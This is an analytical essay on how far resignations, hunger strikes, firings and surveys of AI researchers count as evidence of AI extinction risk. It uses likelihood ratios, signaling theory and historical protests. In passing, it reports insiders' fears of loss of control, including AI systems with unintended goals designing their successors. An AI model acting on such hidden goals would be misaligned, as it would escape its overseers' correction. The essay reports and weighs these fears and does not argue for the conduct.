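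Hubinger's reply fits the legal model better than Coxon's resignation does. He was still working for Anthropic when he said that it had no plan. The remark reflected badly on his employer, and few people were better placed to know whether it was true. He may have risked little by making it, though, since Anthropic's own prospectus discusses catastrophic risks at length.

Hubinger's 10% figure is a personal estimate, and it covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, which was about the end of the decade. Someone could think extinction more than 10% likely by 2036 but very unlikely by 2030. Hubinger therefore confirmed Coxon's report about beliefs inside the company more fully than Coxon's timing.

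Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also agreed with much of the warning. Four days after the resignation, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models become critically capable "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The next day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying, "We need to slow down." *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, reports that Amodei told CNN that same day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

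They agreed less about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. As paddo points out, Amodei wrote in his essay on the subject that slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Both men accept that extinction is possible and the danger is serious, but they disagree about whether Anthropic is acting responsibly and whether development should stop. Coxon's loss of his equity doesn't help an outsider decide between them, because each could sincerely believe his own course was safer.

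Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a claim to be disinterested, which is weaker than a claim to be speaking against his own interest. He could make the stronger claim because he kept his OpenAI equity, which would probably lose value if governments responded to his warning by banning more capable models.

A shareholder's equity might gain value if investors took a warning of extinction as proof that AI is about to become immensely powerful. Marcus thinks this usually happens, and that talk of doom has made the leading AI companies richer over the past decade. If he is right, even a shareholder's warning of extinction isn't clearly against their financial interest. Reporting that the company skipped a safety test would be against that interest, because it gives investors nothing to be excited about.

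### Accepting his sincerity and rejecting his forecast

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Coxon acted in good faith. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He takes other dangers seriously, such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and the misuse of biology.

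Lambert's main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement (RSI). The usual case for RSI is that progress is fast and already depends heavily on AI tools, which are superhuman in some fields, so AI will increasingly improve itself until it is superhuman in all the areas that matter. Lambert replies that people and organisations will remain bottlenecks in building models and deciding how to use resources. He also thinks models may become superhuman at mathematics and software engineering while remaining poor at intuition and creativity. He calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement" because he expects much smaller gains from each round than believers in RSI do.

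Coxon's resignation can't settle this. He knows more than most people about how quickly models improve because he spent years in pretraining, but Lambert works on models too. Observers would learn more from whether AI research keeps accelerating as AI does more of it.

Lambert also doubts that working at a leading lab improves a person's judgement about the future. He says that people there, especially at Anthropic, operate with "a religious energy", and that living among colleagues who share it distorts their view of technical progress. If he is right, insiders lose part of their advantage. Suppose the culture raised an employee's chance of believing in the danger to 90% if it were real and to 60% if it weren't. The reliability ratio would then be 1.5, lower than the outsider's 2, even though the employee knew far more.

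However, Lambert admits that many of these researchers bet on AI early and have forecast its abilities better than he could have. That record is a good reason to listen to their predictions about what models will be able to do, but a weaker reason to believe them about extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems would have and how people would respond.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, concentrates on those later steps. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) called Coxon's account a plausible firsthand view of dangerous thinking at the labs, but said Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon. A day later, he rejected extinction by 2030 outright. He argued that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need a way to kill everyone. He said he had never seen anyone who warns of extinction address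 that step convincingly, and that Coxon had not yet tried.

This is a fair objection to the posts, which are short and contain more assertion than argument, but a good argument could still exist. Marcus also accepts that AI could cause serious harm, and his criticism is aimed more at the forecast for 2030.

The way Coxon announced his resignation raised a different suspicion. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspects that he had also asked safety groups to share the news. Lambert calls this normal practice and sees no conspiracy in it. The publicity does reduce the net cost of Coxon's protest, but only to the extent that he could foresee it. According to paddo, a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, reached about 6 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million.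 Coxon's had reached 169 million by 13 September. He could reasonably have hoped for an audience like theirs, but not for one 28 times the size of Leike's.

### Whether the belief came before the job

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI and has spent much of his career trying to build it, thinks the public misunderstood Jacob Coxon's story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says he first took Coxon for a programmer who grew alarmed by his own work. He now describes Coxon as someone who already feared AI, took jobs at the labs to change them from within, and deliberately timed his departure.

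Goertzel's evidence is mostly about Coxon's past connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. In 2021, before working on large models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. The college reportedly received money from the movement's funds. In 2022, he won a scholarship for work on the long-term future from a foundation that supports the movement. Goertzel puts the amount at $20,159, citing another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and says that public records no longer seem to confirm it.

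Coxon's fellowship and scholarship show that he knew people who worried about AI and was probably interested in the subject, but not how likely he thought extinction was in 2022. Pretraining is also an odd job for someone who joined a lab to restrain it, because better pretraining makes models more capable. Still, Goertzel may well be right that the belief came first, and he grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". His argument is about what the resignation adds to the case for danger.

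If Coxon was already afraid when he joined the lab, nothing he saw there can have caused his fear, although it could have strengthened or weakened it. An observer should therefore ask how likely he was to still be afraid after three years inside. Suppose that 95% of the people who join a lab afraid of AI stay afraid if the danger is real, and 80% do if it isn't, because what they see reassures the rest. Their continued fear then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which would raise an observer's credence that the danger is real from 10% to just under 12%.

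A change of mind would be much stronger evidence. Suppose that 30% of those who join as sceptics become afraid if the danger is real, and only 5% do if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is now 6, so the same observer's probability that the danger is real rises from 10% to 40%. The convert's belief is better evidence than the lifelong believer's, even if both hold it with the same confidence and gave up the same equity.

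| Belief before the job | Belief after it | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | Afraid | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Afraid | Reassured | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Sceptical | Afraid | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Sceptical | Sceptical | 70% | 95% | 0.74 |

Observers rarely hear from people in the second row, who join a lab expecting disaster and are reassured by what they find. Their change of mind would be good evidence against the danger, but it gives them no reason to resign or contact a newspaper. The ratio in the third row, for sceptics who become believers, also depends on why they convert. If colleagues' religious energy would convert 20% of sceptics even when there was no danger, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5.

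Goertzel's argument works less well against what Coxon's message says about the labs. Whatever Coxon believed about extinction in 2022, he was willing to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but by September 2026 he no longer was. Mills reports that Coxon finally quit because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win grew. His view of the labs seems to have changed, and because he knew them well, that change is evidence about their conduct.

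Kokotajlo was publishing forecasts of rapid AI progress in 2021, before OpenAI hired him, so his fear of AI also came before the job. But he lost confidence in the company while working there.

### What forfeited equity costs

Headlines usually give the value of forfeited equity at the latest share price. The cost to the person who gives it up can be much smaller. A rough formula is

$$C = F \times v \times h \times l + L$$

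where $F$ is the value of the equity at today's price, $v$ is the chance that it would vest if the researcher stayed, $h$ is the price they expect to sell at as a fraction of today's, and $l$ is the chance that they live to spend the money. $L$ is the loss in later earnings. All of these are the researcher's own estimates at the time of resigning, and the formula ignores tax.

For vested equity, $v$ is 1. Unvested equity is closer to pay for work that the employee hasn't done yet, and the company may dismiss the employee before it vests. Most people who resign keep their vested equity and lose only the unvested part. Kokotajlo was unusual because he put vested equity at risk.

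A hypothetical researcher has $1 million of equity that vests in a year. She thinks that if she stays, she has a 90% chance of still having the job then. She plans to spend the money in about five years, and expects her next job to pay $100,000 a year less until then. If she isn't worried about AI or the stock market, resigning costs her $900,000 in expected equity and $500,000 in pay.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within five years, with the danger spread evenly over that time. The equity is worth only half as much to her, because she may not be alive to spend it. The lost pay also matters less to her, but the reduction is smaller than half because she would probably live to enjoy the early years' pay.

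A second researcher doesn't fear extinction but thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI market will soon crash, which would make the equity worthless and eliminate the difference in pay. A third has neither worry, but a rival company has offered to replace everything he loses.

| Researcher expects | Cost in equity | Cost in later earnings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | $900,000 | $500,000 | $1,400,000 |
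| 50% chance of extinction | $450,000 | $375,000 | $825,000 |
| 50% chance of a market crash | $450,000 | $250,000 | $700,000 |
| An equal offer from a rival | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Fear of extinction makes giving up equity a smaller sacrifice than it looks, but not a worse signal. In Spence's terms, the fear is the hidden quality that makes the signal cheaper. Suppose that resigning in public brings attention and a new career worth $1 million, which the researcher can enjoy immediately. Someone who expects no disaster would lose $400,000 by leaving, and so would stay. Someone who fears extinction would leave and gain $175,000, because they place less value on equity that pays out later.

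The person who expects a crash would come out $300,000 ahead by leaving, so they would resign too. That person may believe the opposite of what the resignation seems to imply, for example that AI is overrated and investors are about to notice. Observers can use forfeited equity to distinguish people who are content from people who aren't, but they have to rely on a person's words to learn whether that person expects too much from AI or too little.

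The argument that equity is worth less to a researcher who expects extinction also assumes that she wants the money for her own later life. If she wants to spend it on preventing extinction, her fear makes the money more valuable to her and giving it up a greater sacrifice. This could easily apply to someone influenced by effective altruism, whose followers often give away a large part of what they earn. An observer would need to know how she planned to use the money to judge how much she sacrificed.

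The equity's value to a person also depends on what else they own. Suppose that halving someone's wealth always hurts equally, however rich they are. Kokotajlo stood to lose $1.7 million, about 85% of what his family had, which is equivalent to halving their wealth 2.7 times. For an executive worth $20 million, losing the same amount would be equivalent to about an eighth of a halving. By this measure, the loss would hurt Kokotajlo's family about 21 times as much.

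Coxon's financial sacrifice is probably better measured by the equity that would have vested had he stayed until November than by the total value of his Anthropic grant. Once he had decided to leave the industry, he was going to lose most of the grant anyway. His remaining choice was whether to leave in September or wait until November, when his first equity would vest. His OpenAI equity made losing the November equity easier to bear.

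Neither kind of pessimism explains this choice well. Even if he thought AI might kill everyone by 2030, he would still expect to be alive in November. Fear of a crash would explain the choice only if he expected the crash within weeks or expected to have to hold the equity for a long time. But Anthropic first sold shares to the public less than two weeks after his vesting date. So he probably either found the thought of doing the work for another two months hard to bear, or thought the warning was too urgent to wait.

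Coxon may also have seen that giving up his equity would make people believe him. He himself told Mills that he had left before any of it vested, and that detail became the headline. Goertzel notes that Coxon hopes to keep explaining to the public what the next few years of AI will look like, as Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, does. Being known for giving up money would help him do that work, but the work, like Michaël Trazzi's organising, would appeal mainly to someone who believes in the risk.

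### When the company imposes the cost

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

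The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He considered talking to METR to be his job.

Being fired costs an employee as much as resigning, but it is weaker evidence of what the employee believes. These three did not choose to lose their jobs, so only the risk they knowingly took counts as a signal. If Korbak thought he was simply doing his job, he may have expected no penalty, in which case his dismissal shows little about how strongly he fears AI.

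The dismissals may still be evidence about how responsibly OpenAI is acting. If the researchers' account is right, the company punished people for speaking to an outside evaluator. If OpenAI's is right, it enforced its rules on sensitive information, as many employers would. Either way, extinction is not much more or less likely.

In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If so, it is harder to tell what the researchers who still work there believe, because those who are worried have more reason to keep quiet.

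## How much many protesters add to one

News coverage of a protest usually describes one person, such as a researcher who has resigned or a man on hunger strike. It hardly ever gives the number of protesters out of everyone in the same position, such as six of 1,000, which would be far more useful.

In the earlier example of a costly protest, a person had a 0.604% chance of protesting if the danger was real and a 0.307% chance if it wasn't. If an observer picked one person in advance and that person protested, the likelihood ratio would be about 2. But reporters don't pick people in advance. They look for anyone who is protesting. If each of $n$ people has a chance $p$ of protesting, the chance that at least one of them does is

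$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Among 1,000 people, the chance that at least one protests is 99.8% if the danger is real and 95.4% if it isn't. The news that somebody has protested therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. The number of protesters is much more informative, as the table shows for an observer who starts with a 5% credence that the danger is real.

| Protesters among 1,000 people | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
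|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| Exactly 1 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Exactly 3 | 0.39 | 2.0% |
| Exactly 6 | 3.0 | 14% |
| Exactly 10 | 45 | 70% |

Seeing only one protester is evidence against the danger, because the observer should have expected about six if the danger was real and three if it wasn't.

The pool of possible hunger strikers is huge, because anyone can sit down outside an office and stop eating, and millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone. Even if only one in a million of them would ever fast over it, someone would probably do so whether or not the danger was real.

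Fewer people could resign from AI companies than could protest, so a count of resignations could be more informative. In the HuffPost Greece article *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, Nikitas (2026) lists Jacob Coxon and nine other researchers who left AI companies with a warning. They had no common demand. Some feared extremely powerful future systems, while others objected to how companies use today's tools or wanted more freedom for researchers to speak. Fewer than ten of these resignations therefore bear on extinction.

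The count of ten also doesn't give a rate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The companies must employ at least that many people, so ten is under 1% of their staff. Calculating a proper rate would require a complete list of resignations, the number of safety researchers at each company in each year, and the number who left for ordinary reasons. No such count seems to be public. Without one, observers can mistake growth in the industry for growth in alarm. If a company doubled its staff every year, public resignations could rise from two to four to eight without any change in the rate.

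Even an observer who knew the exact resignation rate would have to guess how many resignations to expect if the danger were small. Comparing groups of employees might help. If people who see the most worrying test results resign more often than equally well-paid colleagues who haven't seen them, those results may be part of the reason.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

The likelihood ratio of 45 for ten protesters depends on each of them being a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the woman with the umbrella-carrying neighbour has a second neighbour who also carries an umbrella and is just as good a guide to the weather. If the two men judge the sky separately, their likelihood ratios of 4 multiply to 16, and her credence in rain rises from 20% to 80%. If they both follow the same newspaper forecast, the second umbrella adds no evidence, and her credence rises only to 50%.

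For two pieces of evidence, $E_1$ and $E_2$, multiplying is correct if

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H) \times P(E_2 \mid H)$$

and the same holds when $H$ is false. In words, the two must be independent given the truth. Two good weather-watchers will still tend to carry umbrellas on the same days, because both respond to rain. What matters is whether they tend to make the same mistakes on dry days.

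### Thirteen witnesses

*The Argument from Miracles*, by the philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2009), shows how fast these products can grow. The McGrews apply the argument from martyrdom to thirteen men who said they had seen Jesus alive after his execution and were willing to die for saying so. They estimate that each man's behaviour is at least 1,000 times as probable if the resurrection happened as if it didn't. Multiplied together, the thirteen factors come to $10^{39}$. The McGrews add a factor of 100 for the women who reported an empty tomb and 1,000 for Paul's conversion, which makes $10^{44}$. Someone who had put the odds against the resurrection at $10^{40}$ to 1 would then be more than 99.99% sure that it had happened.

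The thirteen men knew each other, so their testimonies may not have been independent, as the $10^{39}$ assumes. Let $c$ be the chance that, if there was no resurrection, some single cause would have led all thirteen to testify anyway. The chance of their testimony if the claim is false is then at least $c$, so the combined likelihood ratio can't be higher than $1/c$. If $c$ is one in a million, the ratio can't be higher than a million, however many witnesses there are. To get to $10^{39}$, an observer would need to be practically certain that no shared cause led the men to testify, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that certain about a group of friends two thousand years ago.

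The McGrews anticipated this objection. They quote the logician John Venn, who thought that collusion could seldom be ruled out, and the statistician William Kruskal, who advised, "Do not multiply lightly." They agree that independence "almost certainly breaks down" among the thirteen, but argue that this makes the group's persistence even stronger evidence than the product suggests. They reason that a liar who heard that a fellow liar had been executed would be tempted to recant, and that one liar's stubbornness would hardly inspire another to die, whereas people who know they are telling the truth can encourage one another.

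This is a decent reply to the theory that the apostles made the story up together. It is weaker against the theory that they shared an honest mistake, because sincere people encourage each other whether or not they are right. The McGrews answer that the apostles claimed to have talked and eaten with Jesus over several weeks, and that such detailed matching hallucinations would be almost impossible. That may justify a very small $c$, but then the argument rests on that one estimate about the group, and multiplying thirteen separate factors adds nothing to it.

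All thirteen testimonies also reach us through the same few books, so an error in those books could affect them all at once. The McGrews acknowledge that their calculation assumes the gospels and Acts are generally reliable, and that it would show little if they weren't. *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection* objects that defenders of the resurrection gather evidence that the writers were honest and well informed, then use that conclusion to support very improbable events without asking whether the improbable reports should make them trust the writers less.

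### Shared reasons among AI protesters

People who protest over AI often know each other too. The London hunger strike began a few days after the first one in San Francisco, and Sky Parker joined Elliot Callender's fast. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine AI experts, and it credited his post with prompting people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to come forward.

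Coxon probably had more effect on the timing of these people's statements than on their beliefs, since few researchers would form a view about extinction in two days. So their statements may well reveal what they already believed. The harder problem is that they may have got those beliefs from the same source.

Suppose ten researchers all fear AI because they read the same argument. Suppose also that an argument this persuasive would have an 80% chance of existing if the danger were real and a 40% chance if it weren't, since clever people can build a convincing case for something false. The ten researchers' beliefs then have a combined likelihood ratio of 2, the same as one researcher's belief would. Multiplying ten ratios of 2 to get 1,024 would wrongly treat their beliefs as independent evidence.

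Researchers usually check an argument as well as read it. Suppose each of the ten would have a 10% chance of finding a flaw if there was one. The chance that all ten would miss it is 35%, so if all ten are still convinced, the likelihood ratio rises from 2 to 5.7. The true ratio may be lower, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The observer also has to know how many people checked. If ten others found a flaw and quietly moved on to different work, the ten who still believe are much weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

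Funding can have a similar effect without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation gives scholarships to people who already worry about AI, the field will fill with worried people whether or not the danger is real. Coxon's scholarship from a foundation that supports effective altruism may have worked like this. Companies select in the other direction, because people who think it is wrong to build advanced AI seldom apply for jobs building it.

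In September 2026, several prominent researchers gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Evan Hubinger had given a similar figure. Nanda and Hubinger may have confirmed each other's work, but 10% is also a round figure that people who talk to each other could settle on. An observer would learn more if a third researcher, from outside their circle, had reached a similar estimate by different reasoning.

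### Expected and unexpected protesters

A large crowd can also be uninformative because many of its members would have come anyway. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) studies a political leader who looks at the size of a protest before deciding whether to change a policy. Each citizen has some private information about whether the change would be good and must give something up to protest.

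Some citizens are extremists, who want the change so much that they protest whatever their private information suggests, hoping to push the leader into it. Some moderates care so little which policy wins that protesting isn't worth the trouble. The remaining moderates, whom Lohmann calls activist, protest only if their information favours change, so they are the only protesters whose turnout is informative. A rational leader subtracts the expected number of extremists from the crowd and changes the policy only if enough protesters are left.

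Suppose 100 known campaigners come to every protest, and another 400 people would consider coming. Of those 400, 60 turn up if they have seen strong signs of danger, and 20 if they have seen weak signs. The leader should read a crowd of 160 as a warning but not a crowd of 120, even though the second crowd is three-quarters the size of the first. If the campaigners have recruited 40 new members since the last protest, a crowd of 160 is not a warning either.

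About 150 people rallied outside Anthropic on the day of its share sale. To apply Lohmann's model, an observer would want to know how many had never protested about AI before. Ben Goertzel's complaint about Coxon fits the model too. Coxon was more like the campaigners who always come if he had feared AI for years, but he was one of the moderates a leader can learn from if he joined the labs with an open mind.

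An extremist in this sense may be right and may have excellent reasons, but their latest protest isn't new information. Observers should decide who counts as an extremist before the protest. Otherwise they can dismiss every protester as the kind of person who protests, and they would learn nothing from a turnout of any size.

Lohmann's model fits AI less well because it assumes that every citizen knows something the leader doesn't, whereas most people at a rally about extinction know only what they have read. A surge of moderates may therefore show that a frightening article has spread widely.

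### The most worried person in a crowd

The people who act may also differ from the rest by chance. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member could do something that affects everyone, such as publishing research that might help to make a weapon. All of them want what is best, and each estimates, with some random error, whether the act would do good. If everyone follows their own estimate, the act goes ahead when just one person makes a large enough error.

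In the model, the act's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the act would do good. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20.

One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the threat of a German bomb.

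The statistics behind the curse apply to hunger strikes, although a hunger strike isn't a true case of it because it doesn't force anything on the rest of the world. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and more so in a larger group. Suppose the evidence justifies a 5% credence in extinction, but individual judgements vary, with one standard deviation multiplying or dividing the odds by 3. The most worried of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the middle and put the chance of extinction at around 65%. If the evidence justified only 1%, the most worried person would still say around 26%, so an observer who hears only from that person learns more about the size of the group than about AI.

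This would matter less if people's decisions to protest depended mainly on factors such as altruism or having activist friends, rather than on how likely they think extinction is. The protester might then hold a fairly ordinary view of the risk.

Protesters can also correct for the problem themselves. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such a group ask what their estimate would be if they knew it was the highest. When four people share the decision, and their errors are as large as the real variation between good and bad acts, each should act only if their estimate is above 1, not merely above 0. If a protester has already become less confident because equally informed colleagues aren't protesting, observers shouldn't discount the protester's view again for the same reason.

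The curse applies at least as well to the companies. If ten of them separately judge whether it is safe to build a powerful system, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An observer who discounts a protester's fears for this reason should also discount the confidence of the company's leaders.

The advice in *The Unilateralist's Curse* to conform more is harder to accept than the paper's statistics. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support this advice. But that debate is about when people should act alone, and a lone dissenter can be well worth having even if dissenters' estimates are usually too high.

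### What silence shows

If protests are evidence for the danger, their absence must be evidence against it. One person's silence is extremely weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.997 using the chances above. But if all 1,000 people stayed silent independently, the combined ratio would be 0.05, which is strong evidence that the danger isn't real.

But people in one company tend to keep quiet for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a contract or a fear of dismissal would silence all 1,000 of them, whatever they believed. The likelihood ratio for complete silence rises from 0.05 to 0.91, so the observer learns almost nothing from it. OpenAI's old exit agreements could have had this effect, and so could its dismissal of three safety researchers.

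Colleagues may have a further reason to stay silent even when they think a warning is right. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a hospital where one employee reports a problem and the others decide whether to back the report. Those who give evidence invite questions about their own conduct and risk their reputations if managers reject the report, so it is safer to speak only when many others will. As a result, colleagues who privately believe the report can all stay silent. Ercole argues that protecting the original whistleblower doesn't solve this, because the colleagues still face the same risks.

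An AI researcher who publicly confirmed that a colleague's fears were justified would similarly be asked why they had helped to build the system. The comparison is imperfect because hospital staff can confirm what happened on a ward, while an AI researcher would often be confirming a forecast. Hubinger also backed Coxon in public within hours, so the pressure to keep quiet doesn't silence everyone.

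Other researchers stay because they think they can do more good inside. They may expect AI to be dangerous and believe that careful people should be involved when a company builds it. Their pay may make that belief easier to hold, but it isn't silly, and it leads people who fear extinction to keep their jobs.

Many of those who stay have said they are worried. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories say there is "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. According to Fortune (2026), one of the signatories' main concerns was that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend might design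 their successors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as writing that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act".

These people had little to lose by signing, especially once their bosses had signed, and the statement doesn't mention extinction. Still, the 1,171 employees who kept their jobs shouldn't be counted as evidence against Coxon, because they agree with much of what he said about the technology. Their staying is better evidence about the company's conduct than about the technology, since someone who thought their employer was reckless would have more reason to leave. But it is weak evidence even about conduct, because the statement gives another explanation for staying, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

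*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would make silence easier to interpret. Researchers at the leading labs, including Chinese ones, would pledge to walk out if enough others did. Pledging would involve little sacrifice until the number of pledges neared the level that would trigger a walkout, so researchers who are waiting for others to act could reveal themselves. A low count would then be somewhat better evidence that few researchers wanted to stop, provided researchers trusted the organisers to keep their names secret.

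### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people whether or not they have protested. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey of AI researchers that the group ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants. One of its several questions about extinction asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

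The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave much higher answers. For example, if four in five researchers answered 5% and the rest answered 61%, the survey would produce these figures. A reporter looking for alarmed researchers would find plenty in that minority. Anyone who knows the survey should already expect a few of these researchers to resign, and would therefore learn little from hearing that one has.

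*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much survey answers depend on who turns up. Before an event at Harvard University on AI and existential risk, the audience answered a question similar to the one AI researchers had been asked. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to self-selection. It also notes that the audience was surveyed more than two years later, and that the question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

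Surveys have selection effects too. If a fifth of researchers are very worried, and the worried are twice as likely to answer, they will make up a third of the respondents. The wording also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. Researchers also sacrifice nothing to back up their survey answers, although they have little reason to lie.

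In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, using an open question to avoid suggesting an answer. The team reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not the main answer. This is consistent with the median of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

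The UCL sample was fairly positive about AI as a whole. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks. About four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% favoured it. But the team collected these answers in mid-2024, before companies released the reasoning models that drove much of the later progress.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That is a stronger position than opposing the fastest possible pace, and more people held it, so opinion may have shifted a good deal in two years. However, the two surveys used different questions and different respondents, which could explain part of the difference. Asking the same researchers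 the same question every year would show more clearly whether opinion was moving, including among people who would never resign or go on hunger strike.

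## What past hunger strikes did to public opinion and policy

Besides being believed, hunger strikers usually want somebody to free a prisoner, change a law or stop building something. Over the past century, many have got at least part of what they wanted. Whether that record should make an observer more inclined to believe the next hunger striker depends on how hunger strikes succeed.

### How suffering works on an audience

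In *When Costs are Benefits*, the sociologist Biggs (2014) uses the term "communicative suffering" for protests such as hunger strikes, in which the harm to the protester is part of the message. Workers on strike also suffer, because they lose wages, but they hurt their employer by stopping production. Biggs points out that if a wealthy socialist offered to replace their wages, they would accept at once. A hunger striker can't accept a secret meal, because it would ruin the protest.

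Observers of such a protest may see voluntary sacrifice, in which people choose to suffer for a cause, unequal harm, in which someone with power hurts a person who doesn't hit back, or both. Observers saw voluntary sacrifice in 1930, when Gandhi and eighty followers walked more than 200 miles to the sea to defy a British tax on salt. They saw both when police later clubbed row after row of unresisting marchers at the Dharasana salt works.

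How people interpret a protest also depends on whose side they are on. Biggs quotes a white woman in Selma, Alabama, who wrote to the president in 1965 claiming that Black leaders had bombed their own homes and churches. People who dislike a hunger striker can likewise suspect that the striker is secretly eating or is mad.

Biggs lists seven effects on three audiences.

| Audience | What they see | Effect on them |
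|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Unequal harm | Sympathy with the victims and anger at the authorities |
| Supporters | Voluntary sacrifice | Gratitude, and a feeling that they should contribute too |
| Supporters | Voluntary sacrifice | Trust that the protesters are committed |
| The wider public | Unequal harm | Doubt that the authorities' rule is legitimate |
| The wider public | Voluntary sacrifice | Respect for the protesters' courage |
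| Authorities | Unequal harm | Shame |
| Authorities | Voluntary sacrifice | Realisation that punishment won't deter the protesters |

He supports the list with historical examples and doesn't measure the size of any effect, but he thinks the two effects on authorities are minor. A protest has to get the wider public's attention before it can affect them in other ways, and suffering attracts attention because it makes news.

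Gandhi's first political fast, in 1918, shows how supporters come to trust a leader. Locked-out textile workers in Ahmedabad complained that he came and went by car and ate well while they suffered. The next day he vowed to give up food and cars until they won a 35% raise. The employers agreed to a compromise two days later. The fast proved his commitment to the workers, but it also put pressure on the employers, and nobody can say how much each effect contributed to the compromise.

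Of the seven effects, only the public's doubt about the authorities involves evidence about the cause itself. Before 1960, many shops in the American South sold goods to Black customers but refused to serve them lunch. White people in the North could not tell from speeches how much this hurt, because segregationists also described themselves as oppressed. Protesters who were arrested for trying to buy lunch gave credible evidence of how much it hurt by spending weeks in jail instead of paying a fine.

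Pressure works differently from all seven, because the opponent can give in while still thinking the striker is completely wrong. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, distinguished Gandhi's fasts, which aimed to convert an opponent, from hunger strikes, which aim to force a concession without trying much to convert anyone. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine* (2023) adopts Sharp's definition and gives an example of the fear that makes such pressure work. An Israeli official, asked how a hunger striker could harm the public, replied that a death would cause riots in prison and elsewhere.

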